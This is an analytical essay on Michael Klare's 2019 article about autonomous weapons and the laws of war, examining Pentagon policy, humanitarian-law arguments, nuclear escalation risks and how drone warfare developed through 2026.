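# Michael Klare's "Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Laws of War" (2019): its argument and what has happened since

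## What the article said about autonomous weapons in 2019

*Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Laws of War* is an article by Michael T. Klare about weapons that can choose and attack targets without a human order. It appeared in the March 2019 issue of *Arms Control Today*, the journal of the Arms Control Association, a private American group that promotes limits on weapons. Klare is professor emeritus of peace and world security studies at Hampshire College in Massachusetts and a senior visiting fellow at the association. DefenseScoop, a trade news site, has also described him as a board member of the association. The article was the second in a series, "Arms Control Tomorrow", on new military technologies and what they mean for war and arms control. The series opened with a general introduction in December 2018, and later articles covered hypersonic missiles, cyberattacks and the automation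 of nuclear command. Klare revised the article as chapter 2 of the February 2023 report *Assessing the Dangers*.

Klare argued that rivalry among the United States, Russia and China was pushing their armed forces to give machines more and more of the decision to attack, before anyone knew how far those machines could be trusted. He feared that this would lead to attacks that broke the laws of war (the treaties and customs that limit how wars are fought) and to a crisis that escalated into nuclear war. Very few autonomous weapons were in use when he wrote, so he thought diplomats still had time to ban or restrict them, but they had to act before the weapons spread.

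### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Klare used the US Department of Defense's definition of an autonomous weapon system. Once a person has switched it on, such a weapon "can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator", where "engage" means attack. He divided it into four components: a platform, such as a drone aircraft, ship or ground vehicle, that carries the rest; sensors that scan the surroundings; processing systems that classify the objects the sensors detect; and algorithms that start an attack when one of those objects is an allowable target. A reconnaissance drone may well have everything except the attack algorithms.

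Klare wrote that few weapons in service had all four. He excluded the Phalanx, a US naval gun that can fire by itself at planes and missiles attacking its ship, because it cannot go looking for targets and a crew always stands by to take over. But he quoted only the first sentence of the official definition, which comes from the Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012). The full definition, in the directive's glossary, also includes "human-supervised" weapons, which an operator can override but which need no further human input after activation. The Phalanx is therefore an autonomous weapon under US policy. The directive allows human-supervised weapons to defend crewed ships and bases against very fast or massed attacks, so long as they do not select people as targets.

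The department classifies many guided missiles as semi-autonomous. They can chase a plane or a tank, but a person has chosen that target, and the missile cannot linger over an area in search of another. The department applies the same label to "fire and forget" missiles that lock on to a target only after launch, provided that the crew uses tactics that make it likely the missile's sensors will detect only the targets they chose. The classification therefore depends partly on how people use the weapon, and a small change can alter it. Britain's Brimstone missile, for example, has a mode in which its software looks for a preset type of target inside a set area. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Ground Forces Robotics and Autonomous Systems (RAS) and Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2018) noted that Brimstone would become an autonomous weapon if it were able to loiter and were left permanently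 in that mode.

The Harpy, an Israeli drone, was Klare's clearest example of a truly autonomous weapon. It is a loitering munition, an armed drone that waits over an area for a target to appear and then dives into it. Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon official, described how it works in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published in 2022 by CSIS, a Washington research institute. The Harpy circles for up to nine hours, compares the radio emissions it detects with a stored library of enemy radars, and attacks the source of a match without anyone approving the strike. It is decades old and needs no machine learning, which does not fit well with Klare's account of autonomous weapons as a product of recent advances in artificial intelligence. Those advances might add the ability to recognise targets that do not emit radio signals.

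The article opens with Sea Hunter, a 132-foot crewless ship that the US Navy and the Pentagon's research agency DARPA christened in April 2016. Its designers meant it to roam the oceans for months, find enemy submarines and report their positions to people elsewhere. It carries no weapons, so it does not count as a weapon under the directive, which excludes unarmed craft. Klare was interested in its successors because he thought that swarms of such ships might follow, some of them able to attack submarines on their own.

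Klare dealt with these mixed cases by treating autonomy as a matter of degree. He relied on the Congressional Research Service, which defines autonomy as "the level of independence that humans grant a system to execute a given task" and describes it as a spectrum. This is sensible up to a point, but independence in movement is different from independence in choosing targets, and a machine can have a great deal of one and none of the other. Sea Hunter, for example, can cross an ocean unaided but has no means of sinking another ship. As Allen pointed out, the Pentagon's threshold concerns only selecting and engaging targets. Much of Klare's evidence for a trend is about navigation, and better navigation brings a weapon no closer to that threshold.

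### The programmes behind the trend

Sea Hunter had recently sailed from San Diego to Pearl Harbor and back without a crew. This is the only trial result Klare reported for the programmes he listed. The other programmes were still plans and prototypes. The US Army was about to field-test four designs of the Squad Multipurpose Equipment Transport (SMET), an unarmed vehicle that would carry an infantry squad's supplies for up to 60 miles over 72 hours. The Robotic Combat Vehicle, an armed machine for the most exposed positions at the front, would follow.

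Neither vehicle was close to choosing its own targets. The Congressional Research Service said that an armed SMET could in theory serve as a fully autonomous weapon, but it also reported that ground robots in general needed one soldier to steer each machine through every movement. In January 2019, the Army planned three versions of the combat vehicle, all controlled by operators riding in crewed vehicles. The Congressional Research Service later explained that the Army only hoped better navigation and artificial intelligence might eventually let the vehicles work more independently.

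Klare's best evidence of where the Army was heading was a sentence in its March 2017 robotics strategy, which sets out a path from tethered systems through wireless remote control, teleoperation (an operator driving the machine from a distance) and semi-autonomous functions to "fully autonomous systems". That last phrase covered more than weapons. In the U.S. Army's *RAS Strategy* (2016), a draft of the same document from the previous September, supply convoys reach "full autonomy" when no soldier needs to ride in the lead truck. After describing the path, the draft also includes a pledge to keep humans "in-the-loop or on-the-loop", meaning that people would make the final decision where a system was lethal and could step in where, for example, a vehicle was driving itself. Klare did not quote this pledge, though he acknowledged elsewhere that US officials insisted on a human role.

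Klare's evidence on other countries was weaker. He wrote that Russia's Uran-9, a small robotic tank, and the heavier Vikhr could operate "with some degree of autonomy". The Congressional Research Service report that he used for much of his other material described both as remote-controlled, the Uran-9 from up to 3 kilometres away and the Vikhr from up to 10. The report also cited an account of a Russian plan for remote-controlled and autonomous machines to make up 30 percent of the country's combat power by 2030. About China, Klare said only that it was "reportedly" working on a range of uncrewed air, ground and sea systems, without naming any. He had acknowledged in his 2018 review of *Army of None*, Paul Scharre's book on autonomous weapons, that claims of great Chinese and Russian progress might be exaggerated.

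Most of the article's material on weapons programmes comes from American planning documents, officials' statements and reports written for Congress. These sources are much better evidence of what armed forces wanted than of what engineers could deliver, and the people who write them usually have a programme to defend. The Congressional Research Service expected driving across country, past barbed wire, minefields and ditches, to remain a crucial problem for robotic vehicles for the foreseeable future. According to the trade magazine GPS World, a 2019 study for the US Navy by the research organisation RAND warned that a number of claimed uses of autonomy could be more aspirational than practical. Klare said that most countries had yet to deploy fully autonomous weapons, so the trend he described was in what armed forces hoped to do.

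### How rivalry was supposed to erode human control

Klare begins with the money and lives that autonomous weapons might save. Naval analysts believed that hundreds of robotic vessels might cost no more than one modern destroyer, and that losing a dozen of them would hurt a fleet less than losing a large warship. The Army wanted robots to replace soldiers on foot and in crewed vehicles where the fighting was worst. At the christening of Sea Hunter, Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, imagined "wolfpacks" of uncrewed ships hunting submarines. These reasons would appeal to a military even if it had no serious rival.

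Fear of rivals makes developing autonomous weapons seem more urgent. The Army's 2017 strategy warned that enemies would copy American technological advantages, so the Army had to keep adapting, and President Vladimir Putin had stressed the importance of leading in artificial intelligence. Scharre, whom Klare quoted in his review, thought that the expectation that others would build fully autonomous weapons had become the main rationale for building them, and risked turning into a "self-fulfilling prophecy". A general who believes that China is building a robot army will ask for an American one even if the belief is wrong, so Klare could concede that reports of rivals' progress might be inflated without giving up his argument.

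Klare next argued that states in a hurry might field weapons "well before their abilities and limitations have been fully determined". He gave no example of a state that had done so with an autonomous weapon. The U.S. Army draft says that the service "will not wait for perfection" in off-road driving and tactical decision-making software, but that sentence is about giving soldiers prototypes to test, which is how an army learns what a machine cannot do.

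The last step in Klare's argument is that human oversight shrinks, mostly because machines act faster than people. If one side's weapons pick their targets in a fraction of a second, an opponent who waits for a person to approve every shot will lose. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the US Navy whose work Klare cited, estimated that machines were about a million times faster and concluded that the human control officials wanted was unattainable where a response must be instant. Klare based this step on a November 2018 warning from the Congressional Research Service. The service warned that, although the Pentagon insisted its robotic systems would always have a "man in the loop", it was "possible if not likely" that the US military would feel compelled to develop fully autonomous weapons, either to answer comparable enemy systems or to meet other threats that left no practical role for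 a person.

The warning Klare quotes was originally about ground weapons, but his quotation replaces the word "ground" with an ellipsis, so a forecast about armies reads as one about armed forces in general. The warning comes from a list of issues for Congress to consider, and it is a judgement about incentives rather than a description of an actual programme. The same report also contains contrary evidence. General Paul Selva, then the second-highest officer in the US military, told the Senate in 2017 that he favoured keeping the restriction on such weapons and did not think it reasonable to put robots in charge of whether to take a human life.

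The early steps of this argument rest on what armed forces had openly said they wanted, while the later steps are predictions. Klare still held to the argument in *A Strategy for Reducing the Escalatory Dangers of Emerging Technologies* (2020), the last article of the series, where he again blamed great-power rivalry for the rush to turn new technologies into weapons.

### What the Pentagon's rule required

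How much oversight could be lost depends on how much US policy required. The 2012 directive requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not define "appropriate". This differs from having a human in the loop, which strictly means that a person must approve each attack before it happens. An officer who understands how a Harpy behaves and decides where and when to launch one has exercised a kind of judgment, although no one will approve the particular strike.

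Under the directive, semi-autonomous weapons, human-supervised defences like the Phalanx, and autonomous systems that use non-lethal means, such as jamming, against equipment go through the ordinary approval process. Two under secretaries of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve any other autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding. They must check the testing plans, the safeguards against loss of control and the weapon's legality. If the military need is urgent, the deputy secretary can waive everything except the legal review.

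One provision addresses a case that worried Klare, in which a drone loses contact with its controllers and fires on its own. If a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed craft loses its link, it must not choose targets that no operator had selected. A developer who wanted a lethal weapon to choose its own targets in that situation would have to take it through the senior review.

Many people have read the rule as stricter than it is. The Congressional Research Service thought it precluded fully autonomous weapons. Stop Killer Robots' *New US policy*, a notice from the coalition that campaigns for a ban, told readers that a human must always be "in-the-loop". As late as February 2021 an Army colonel responsible for counter-drone requirements said much the same, and Allen replied in the CSIS commentary that he was "simply wrong". Klare quoted the wording correctly, but he implied that it stood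 in the way of developing weapons under ever less human control, which it did only in part. Under both the 2012 text and the January 2023 version, which Human Rights Watch (2023) judged not radically different, the Pentagon could approve a weapon that attacked without human consent to each strike. The senior review was still a real obstacle, and according to Allen, no part of the department had tried to get a weapon through it by 2022.

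## The dangers Klare saw: unlawful attacks and nuclear escalation

A weapon that passed the Pentagon's senior review would still have to comply with international humanitarian law. Klare doubted that an autonomous weapon could, and he named two rules it was likely to break. Distinction requires attackers to tell military targets from civilians and attack only the former. Proportionality forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive for the military advantage anticipated. He also feared that drones hunting for missile submarines could frighten a nuclear power into launching. He gave each danger only a few sentences, so most of the reasoning for and against his view comes from other writers.

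### Armed trucks under tarpaulins

Klare accepted that a machine might be able to identify targets in a large tank battle, where military vehicles look military. But in many recent wars, fighters have put guns on ordinary pickup trucks and hidden the guns under tarpaulins. He wrote that a "hardened veteran" could perhaps tell such a truck from a civilian one, but a robot probably could not. His only evidence for this comparison was that image-recognition software is easy to fool.

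Such trucks are a hard case because even an accurate classifier can be wrong about most of the trucks it flags when few trucks are armed. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 pickups use a road, 2 of them are armed, and a classifier is right 95 percent of the time about both kinds. On average, it flags 1.9 armed trucks (95 percent of 2) and 4.9 civilian trucks (5 percent of 98), so about 72 percent of the flagged trucks are civilian. At 99 percent accuracy, a third would still be civilian. If half the trucks on the road were armed, only 5 percent of those flagged would be civilian, even at 95 percent accuracy.

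The calculation does not show that people would do better. A soldier who was also right 95 percent of the time would pick out the same mixture of trucks, and Klare gave no error rate for his veteran. A weapon also does not have to fire at everything it flags. If an attack required a second positive result from an equally accurate, independent test, the civilian share would fall to about 12 percent, although a tarpaulin that hid a truck's identity from one test might well hide it from the other. A commander can also keep the weapon away from roads that civilians use.

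That last possibility is central to *Out of the Loop*, a reply to critics by Schmitt and Thurnher (2013), who both taught law at the US Naval War College. They objected that critics were confusing weapons that are unlawful in themselves with lawful weapons used unlawfully. Iraq's Scud missiles in the 1990–91 Gulf War were too inaccurate to fire lawfully at cities, but Iraq could lawfully have fired them at troops in open desert. Similarly, a weapon that cannot tell a soldier from a civilian may be lawful against tanks in a remote desert, or when a warship launches it on the high seas far from shipping routes, so long as it cannot stray. Using it on Klare's road would already be illegal, and a weapon built for city fighting that could not make that distinction would be unlawful in itself.

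Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, also requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian if they are unsure of the person's status. Schmitt and Thurnher took this to mean that a machine must hold its fire whenever a reasonable person with the same information would hesitate. They thought programmers could set a threshold of doubt for each mission but admitted that doing it well would be very difficult. If there is a 72 percent chance that the truck is civilian, the machine clearly must hold its fire.

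They also pointed out that human judgement fails. In 1994 American F-15 pilots flew close enough to look at two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, mistook them for Iraqi helicopters and shot them down. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner because they believed it was descending to attack, although the ship's computers correctly showed it climbing. These cases show that having a person in charge does not guarantee a correct decision. But two disasters can't show how often people err, and they leave out the times a person stopped a machine from making a mistake.

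Schmitt and Thurnher have the better argument on the narrow legal question. Klare's trucks show that some uses of autonomous weapons would break existing law, not that the law cannot deal with them. Their argument that a ban was premature because no such weapon had got past the design stage is weaker, since the Harpy was already in service. They also relied on armed forces to observe the legal limits, whereas Klare argued that armed forces in an arms race might not.

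A stricter rule could avoid some of these judgements. In a working paper, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people directly and allowing the rest to target only objects that are military "by nature". Tanks qualify, but a pickup usually becomes a target only because of how fighters use it, so the proposal would probably forbid autonomous weapons from attacking Klare's trucks.

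### Snipers in a tenement

To illustrate proportionality, Klare imagined snipers firing from a tenement where civilians live. The example is good, but he defined the rule wrongly. He wrote that armed forces must use "no more force than needed to achieve the intended objective", which is closer to military necessity. Article 51(5)(b) of Additional Protocol I prohibits an attack if the expected civilian harm would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The United States has not joined the protocol, but according to Schmitt and Thurnher, the rule is also customary law and therefore still binds the United States.

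An attack can pass Klare's test and fail the legal one, or the reverse. Suppose the least force that will stop two snipers is a bomb that brings down the building on 60 residents. The bombing would pass Klare's test but almost certainly fail the legal one. Firing ten shells at a lone tank in an empty desert when one would be enough fails Klare's test, but it is not disproportionate, because there are no civilians to harm. Klare kept the faulty definition in his 2023 revision.

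A machine could do part of the real calculation. US forces already estimate civilian casualties by a set procedure that takes in the weapon's precision and blast, the construction of nearby buildings and the chance that people are inside. Schmitt and Thurnher saw no reason why software could not follow it. The value of the target is much harder to program because it changes with the battle. Snipers matter more while they have a platoon pinned down than an hour after the platoon has left. Schmitt and Thurnher suggested that people could set limits in advance, for example by letting a weapon attack a tank only if the attack was expected to kill no more than one civilian. Later systems might raise the limit for a concentration of tanks, or lower it for a tank driving away from the front. Schmitt and Thurnher did not expect machines to judge military advantage soundly on their own any time soon.

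On this account, a person still makes the judgement, but makes it early. A pilot can sometimes reconsider up to the moment of impact. With an autonomous weapon, the last human decision may come when an engineer sets the limits, a commander orders the launch, or an operator adjusts the settings by radio. A commander who launches a drone in the morning, knowing that a tenement is empty, has not considered the families who take shelter there in the afternoon. Schmitt and Thurnher recognised this problem and wrote that using the weapon generally becomes less reasonable as more time passes since a person last set it.

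Much depends on how strictly courts and armies apply "reasonable". Under the law, an attack's legality depends on what the attacker expected. If a commander reasonably expects five civilian deaths and the attack kills fifteen, it was lawful so long as five would not have been excessive. This standard is fair to a pilot who has just looked at the target, but it could be far too generous to a commander whose weapon attacks hours after launch, unless launching without knowing what the weapon will find counts as unreasonable. The treaty wording is also hard to apply to such a launch, because the commander must weigh a "concrete and direct" advantage before anyone knows which target the machine will choose.

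In the tenement, attackers would have to obey the proportionality rule and also choose the means that would harm civilians least, if they could do so without losing military advantage. A commander who could stop the snipers just as well with a soldier's rifle, at no serious extra risk, could not lawfully use an autonomous weapon that was likely to kill more residents. Schmitt and Thurnher used this rule to argue against a ban. If the autonomous weapon had better sensors than anything else available, or carried non-lethal arms, banning it would leave the commander free to use something that killed more people. A machine can also wait until someone shoots at it, because it has no life to protect.

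The US government made a similar case in Geneva in March 2019, the month Klare's article appeared, in a working paper on using autonomy to implement international humanitarian law. Sauer (2021), in *Stepping back from the brink*, cited it alongside work by the roboticist Ronald Arkin, who has argued for ethical robots in war, but concluded that the strategic and ethical risks outweighed the military benefits and that states should accept a binding duty to keep meaningful human control. As Klare noted in 2023, a US commission on artificial intelligence also expected "substantial military and even humanitarian benefit" from autonomous weapons, provided that their makers designed and tested them properly. Klare feared that rivalry would cut the testing short, and the commission warned that unchecked use of these weapons around the world could cause unintended escalation.

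### Who answers for the attack

Klare asked who would be accountable if a machine decided to kill and the killing was a crime. In many cases, a person clearly would be. An officer who sends a weapon that cannot recognise civilians into a crowded market has made an unlawful decision, and so has an engineer who knowingly gives it unlawful limits. Schmitt and Thurnher held that the people who launch the weapon, program it or change its settings remain fully responsible for obeying the rule of proportionality.

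When a well-tested weapon that a commander uses with proper care kills civilians through a fault nobody foresaw, the deaths are wrongful, but it is hard to find a person who is guilty of them. Human Rights Watch has called this an accountability gap. Older weapons leave the same gap when a missile loses its guidance and hits a house, and Schmitt and Thurnher compared a malfunctioning autonomous weapon to such a missile. The comparison works for a broken machine but less well for a working one that selects the wrong truck, because no part failed and no person chose that truck.

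The seriousness of the gap in responsibility depends on how often a weapon makes a mistake and who knows about it. Commanders who know that a weapon often mistakes civilian trucks for armed ones are reckless if they send it to a busy road, and they can be held responsible for that. The gap is widest for new weapons whose faults no one has yet discovered. Klare's warning about weapons that are deployed before anyone understands their limits is therefore more persuasive here than his general suggestion that responsibility disappears when a machine decides. He acknowledged that even with people in control, accountability exists "in theory".

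### The Martens clause

Some opponents would reject an autonomous weapon even if it never hit the wrong target. Klare reported that they appeal to the Martens clause, a treaty provision that protects people under principles of humanity and public conscience where no specific rule applies. The Russian diplomat Fyodor Martens proposed it at the Hague peace conference of 1899 to break a deadlock over the powers of occupying armies. Most treaties that prohibit weapons now include some form of it.

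Klare made two small errors about this history. He once dated the Hague Convention to 1898, though he gave the right year later in the article, and he misquoted the clause's "public conscience" as "human conscience". In 2023 he corrected the date but not the quotation. The wording matters somewhat because campaigners treat public conscience as something they can show evidence of. In 2018 Human Rights Watch cited opinion surveys, open letters from scientists and statements by governments.

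In *Banning 'Killer Robots'*, a speech to the Group of Governmental Experts in Geneva, Docherty (2018) argued against autonomous weapons on grounds of humanity. Machines lack the compassion that leads people to limit killing and the judgement to protect civilians in unforeseen situations. They also cannot understand what a human life is worth, so a machine that decides to kill someone treats that person as an object. Better technology might improve machines' judgement, but it would not resolve this objection about dignity.

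Schmitt and Thurnher replied to the point about compassion that emotion also drives people to atrocities, and cited Rwanda, the Balkans and Darfur. A robot does not want revenge, but that does not answer the claim that a machine should not decide to kill a person at all. A better objection is that an artillery shell does not appreciate the value of life either. Human Rights Watch answers that a person makes the final decision in each attack with existing armed drones, but would not with an autonomous weapon. This argument is strong against a drone that hunts "adult male armed with gun", an example Klare used, and much weaker against a Harpy, which looks for radars.

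Lawyers disagree about whether the Martens Clause could make a weapon illegal. Some read it as a reminder that customary law still applies where treaties do not, and others as an independent source of law. The Italian jurist Antonio Cassese took a middle position and used it to interpret unclear rules. The clause also applies only to cases that existing law does not cover. If Schmitt and Thurnher are right that the ordinary rules govern autonomous weapons, the clause may add little, though Human Rights Watch replies that those rules cover the weapons only in general terms. The clause gives states a good reason to write a new rule, but it would be a weak basis for claiming that the weapons are already illegal.

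### The hunted submarine

The other danger Klare describes involves second-strike forces, the nuclear weapons meant to survive an enemy's first attack and strike back. In his scenario, American drones find and trail a Russian or Chinese missile submarine. Russia or China then fears that a first strike is coming and launches the submarine's missiles rather than lose them. He describes a similar hunt for mobile missile launchers on land.

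Recent research suggests that missile submarines will probably remain hard to find. In *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, Sanchez (2026) judged it highly unlikely that a threat to them would emerge in the coming decades. Sanchez examined quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and artificial intelligence. The only combination that would improve detection was artificial intelligence with passive sonar, which listens for a submarine's own noise, and the gains would be gradual. Furgolle (2026) described the move from automated to truly autonomous underwater drones as still at a very early stage.

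Others expect faster change. In September 2025 City St George's, a London university, published a forecast that by the 2030s drones, satellites and seabed cables might make the oceans as transparent to sensors as the skies became to radar. Stefanick (2025) was much more sceptical about hunting American missile submarines, which can hide in tens of millions of square kilometres of ocean. A search for them would be enormously expensive and might find nothing. *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) calculates that warming water is also making submarines harder to detect, by shortening the range of acoustic detection in most areas.

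Stefanick's point about open ocean does not fully apply to Klare's scenario, in which the Americans are the hunters. In the 1980s Soviet missile submarines stayed in defended waters near home, which narrowed the search, but such waters are dangerous for drones. Garlauskas (2026) reported on a war game about Taiwan in *Aquatic Tiger*. Long-range underwater drones showed promise in the game for surveillance and for swarming attacks at chokepoints, but were vulnerable in the shallow, narrow Taiwan Strait. To threaten a whole second-strike force, an attacker would also have to find nearly all the submarines at about the same time, along with the missiles on land.

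The Cold War offers some evidence on whether trailing a submarine looks like an attack. According to CSBA's *Is America's Dominance Below the Seas Coming to an End?*, American attack submarines went into the waters where Soviet missile submarines operated. The Soviet navy responded by keeping its best attack submarines at home as guards, and did not launch its missiles. This single case, from peacetime and with crews on both sides, is weak evidence about drone swarms in wartime. But it shows that a state can respond without launching, and sinking a drone would be an easier choice than sinking a submarine full of sailors.

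Drones could still make an encounter harder to interpret. The trade news site Breaking Defense reported that existing agreements on encounters at sea either require precautions that a crewless ship cannot take, such as posting lookouts around the clock, or apply only to vessels with crews. If a drone came too close, the other side would have no agreed way to tell whether it was aggressive, faulty or badly programmed.

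Klare was vague about who would decide to launch the submarine's missiles. Near the start of his article it is the captain, and later it is Russia or China. A captain could launch alone only if the country had given the submarine both the authority and the technical means to fire without an order, and Klare did not show that either country had. If leaders on land decide, they must first learn of the pursuit, and a submarine that reports it by radio may give away its position. They would also have to prefer starting a nuclear war to losing one submarine, which makes sense only if they already believe that a nuclear attack is coming and that they will soon lose most of their other missiles too. The drones might strengthen that belief, but they could hardly create it by themselves.

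The best experimental evidence for Klare's view comes from a war game about conventional conflict, which Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND reported in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). The players could choose how autonomous their systems were, and they used those settings to signal resolve. The speed of the autonomous systems led to escalation the players had not intended. The researchers called their report exploratory and concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially attempts to calm a conflict. One game can show that such escalation is possible but not how likely it is, and this one did not test whether anyone would go on to use nuclear weapons.

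In a letter in the Arms Control Association's *Keep Human Control Over New Weapons* (2019), the technology entrepreneur Jonathan Rodriguez wrote that Klare's article had missed a more direct danger, the use of artificial intelligence in command roles, where states might give machines the authority to escalate. Klare took up the automation of nuclear command later in the series.

In the 2023 revision Klare still asked whether a captain might launch, but he added a more plausible route to disaster. The mere prospect of swarms that could hunt submarines and mobile missiles might lead nuclear powers to put their weapons on a higher state of alert, which would make an accidental or inadvertent war far more likely. This could happen even if no drone ever found a submarine, as long as leaders believed that their forces were becoming vulnerable. Experts convened by RAND had reached a similar conclusion.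 According to Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018), they thought better intelligence analysis could convince states that their nuclear forces were increasingly exposed, and that those states might take drastic steps in response. Findings like Sanchez's ought to reassure leaders who believe them.

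## How the weapons developed from 2019 to 2026

The dangers Klare described depended on armed forces handing decisions to machines. He predicted "an ever-diminishing human role", leading eventually to "a time when humans are uninvolved entirely". By late 2026 people still chose the target in most drone attacks. Software often steered the drone for the last part of its flight, but the machines Klare named had little to do with that change.

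### The robots Klare named

After taking over Sea Hunter from DARPA, the US Navy received a sister ship, Seahawk, in 2021. In 2022 it put both into a new division in San Diego that experiments with crewless vessels, and in 2023 they sailed to Japan with two larger crewless ships. The Navy did not go on to deploy a swarm of armed submarine hunters. In 2025 it dropped its separate plans for medium and large crewless ships and asked shipbuilders for simpler vessels that could carry weapons or sensors in shipping containers.

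The Army's supply carrier, SMET, reached soldiers. In late 2019 the Army chose an eight-wheeled design from General Dynamics and ordered 624 unarmed vehicles. In 2023 it hired four companies to build prototypes of the Robotic Combat Vehicle, but it ended that programme in 2025, before the vehicle reached soldiers. Army leaders said the vehicle cost too much for something a very cheap drone could destroy.

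In 2018, before Klare wrote about Russia's Uran-9 robot, a Russian military research institute reported problems in its trials in Syria. Operators in built-up areas lost contact with it at 300 to 500 metres instead of the promised 3 kilometres. Russia's defence ministry announced a first unit of Uran-9s in 2021, but the robot rarely appears in published accounts of the war in Ukraine.

In August 2023 the Pentagon turned to cheaper machines with its Replicator initiative, promising thousands of expendable autonomous systems within two years. Press reports put the number delivered by then in the hundreds. In *AI Goes to War*, a March 2026 article for The Nation, Klare described modest progress, writing that operators were meant to control most of America's uncrewed combat systems remotely. He also cited DARPA software that lets groups of drones "find, track, identify, and engage targets" within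 preset rules. DARPA was already flight-testing that software in early 2019, so it is poor evidence of progress since then.

### Libya and Ukraine

In March 2021 a UN panel of experts monitoring the arms embargo on Libya reported what many newspapers took to be the first attack by a killer robot. A year earlier, the Tripoli government's forces had pursued commander Khalifa Haftar's retreating troops with drones and loitering munitions, including the Turkish Kargu-2. The panel called the Kargu-2 a lethal autonomous weapon and said its users had programmed it to attack without a data link to an operator.

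That describes how the weapon could work. The panel did not show that any particular Kargu-2 had chosen its own target in Libya, or say that one had killed anybody. The head of STM, which makes the drone, later said it could not attack unless an operator pressed a button. He had a commercial reason to say so, but no published evidence from Libya contradicts him.

The evidence from Ukraine is much better, and most of it concerns a more limited kind of autonomy. A pilot flies a small drone by watching its video feed, finds a vehicle and marks it on the screen. The software then tracks the marked shape in the video and steers the drone into the vehicle, even if jamming cuts the radio link. Under the Pentagon's definition, the drone is semi-autonomous, like a guided missile, because a person selected the target.

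Kateryna Bondar of CSIS estimated in March 2025 that such guidance raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. At those rates, a unit needs an average of five to ten drones per hit without the software and fewer than two with it. The estimate relies heavily on people who develop and use the technology, so it may be too high. Even so, there is demand for the technology. In July 2025 the software company Auterion said it would supply Ukraine with 33,000 guidance kits under a Pentagon contract.

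Ukraine's raid on Russian bomber bases in June 2025 came closer to something Klare had feared, a drone that loses contact with its controllers and attacks anyway. Ukraine's security service said some drones lost their signal, continued along a planned route under AI control, and struck aircraft. But people had chosen those aircraft as targets beforehand.

Cases in which the machine picked the target are much harder to establish. In October 2023 the Ukrainian company Saker told *New Scientist* that its Scout drone had attacked autonomously on a small scale. Ukraine's military intelligence agency said in June 2025 that a Russian drone, the V2U, could search for and select targets by itself. Saker was describing its own product and the agency an enemy's, and neither identified a strike that outsiders could check. Activists told the Associated Press in November 2026 that drones able to strike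 independently had been used in select instances. The same story, published by ABC News as *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), added that such drones had not been widely rolled out.

### Turtles, tyres and jammers

Klare's main evidence that such weapons would make mistakes was a 2017 experiment in which software repeatedly classified a turtle as a rifle. Anish Athalye and three colleagues at MIT started with a digital model of a turtle and a widely used image classifier, Inception-v3. Complete access to the classifier let them calculate how a small change to the shell's colours would alter the probability it gave to "rifle". A pattern that causes a misclassification in one photograph usually stops working when the camera moves, so they searched for one that raised the average score for "rifle" over many random angles, distances, lighting conditions and backgrounds,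 with a penalty for changes that a person would notice.

Then they 3D-printed the turtle and photographed it 100 times. The classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 photographs, another wrong object in 16, and a turtle in 2. It recognised a printed turtle without the pattern.

Klare presented this as proof that "slight deviations from standardized representations" easily fool such systems. The deviation looked slight, but the researchers had designed it for that one classifier. The experiment shows that an enemy who knows the software and can paint the object may be able to disguise it, but it provides very little evidence of how often a drone will mistake an ordinary pickup for an armed one.

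Later evidence shows that computer vision can be disrupted without inside knowledge or clever paint. In 2024 the chief technology officer of US Central Command said that the car tyres Russia had laid on its bombers' wings made it difficult for many computer-vision models to recognise the aircraft. The same year, Bloomberg reported that soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84 percent of the time, while the Pentagon's Maven software did so about 60 percent of the time, and less than 30 percent in snow. Klare's argument lacked such a comparison with humans, and this one supports it. But it covers one system at one time, and these models have improved quickly.

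Jamming causes more failures than mistaken identity does. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of RUSI, a British defence institute, reported in February 2025 that 60 to 80 percent of Ukraine's small attack drones failed to reach their targets, depending on the pilot's skill and the part of the front. Armies under exactly the pressure Klare described have responded to jamming with terminal guidance, which gives the machine more to do. Both armies also now use drones on a large scale that trail a fibre-optic cable, which nobody can jam and which lets the pilot keep control until the drone hits.

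Autonomous boats have shown more basic faults. Reuters reported in August 2025 that during a US Navy test off California, one drone boat stalled and another hit it and ran over its deck. Future faults may be harder to find. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reported that the Pentagon's budget request would cut its office for operational testing by two-thirds. Although it is only a proposal, the cut is some of the best evidence for Klare's 2019 warning that states might field these weapons before they knew the limits.

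### American rules and the quarrel with Anthropic

The Pentagon revised Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, in January 2023. Michael Horowitz, the official in charge, told Breaking Defense that the revision left the approval requirements unchanged. A new working group would assemble the paperwork for senior officials to decide. *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, as it appears in AGORA, a database of AI policies, also requires a new review if a change to an approved weapon's algorithms, targets or surroundings takes it outside the original approval. This rule is sensible because developers can alter software long after officials have approved the hardware.

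Outsiders can't easily judge whether the process restrains anyone. In 2019 a spokesperson said that no weapon had yet needed the senior review. Breaking Defense pointed out that either no proposed weapon had been both autonomous and lethal enough to need one, or officials had waived it. According to AGORA, Congress has since required the secretary of defense to notify the congressional defence committees of each waiver within 30 days and give the reason, the weapon involved and how long the waiver will last.

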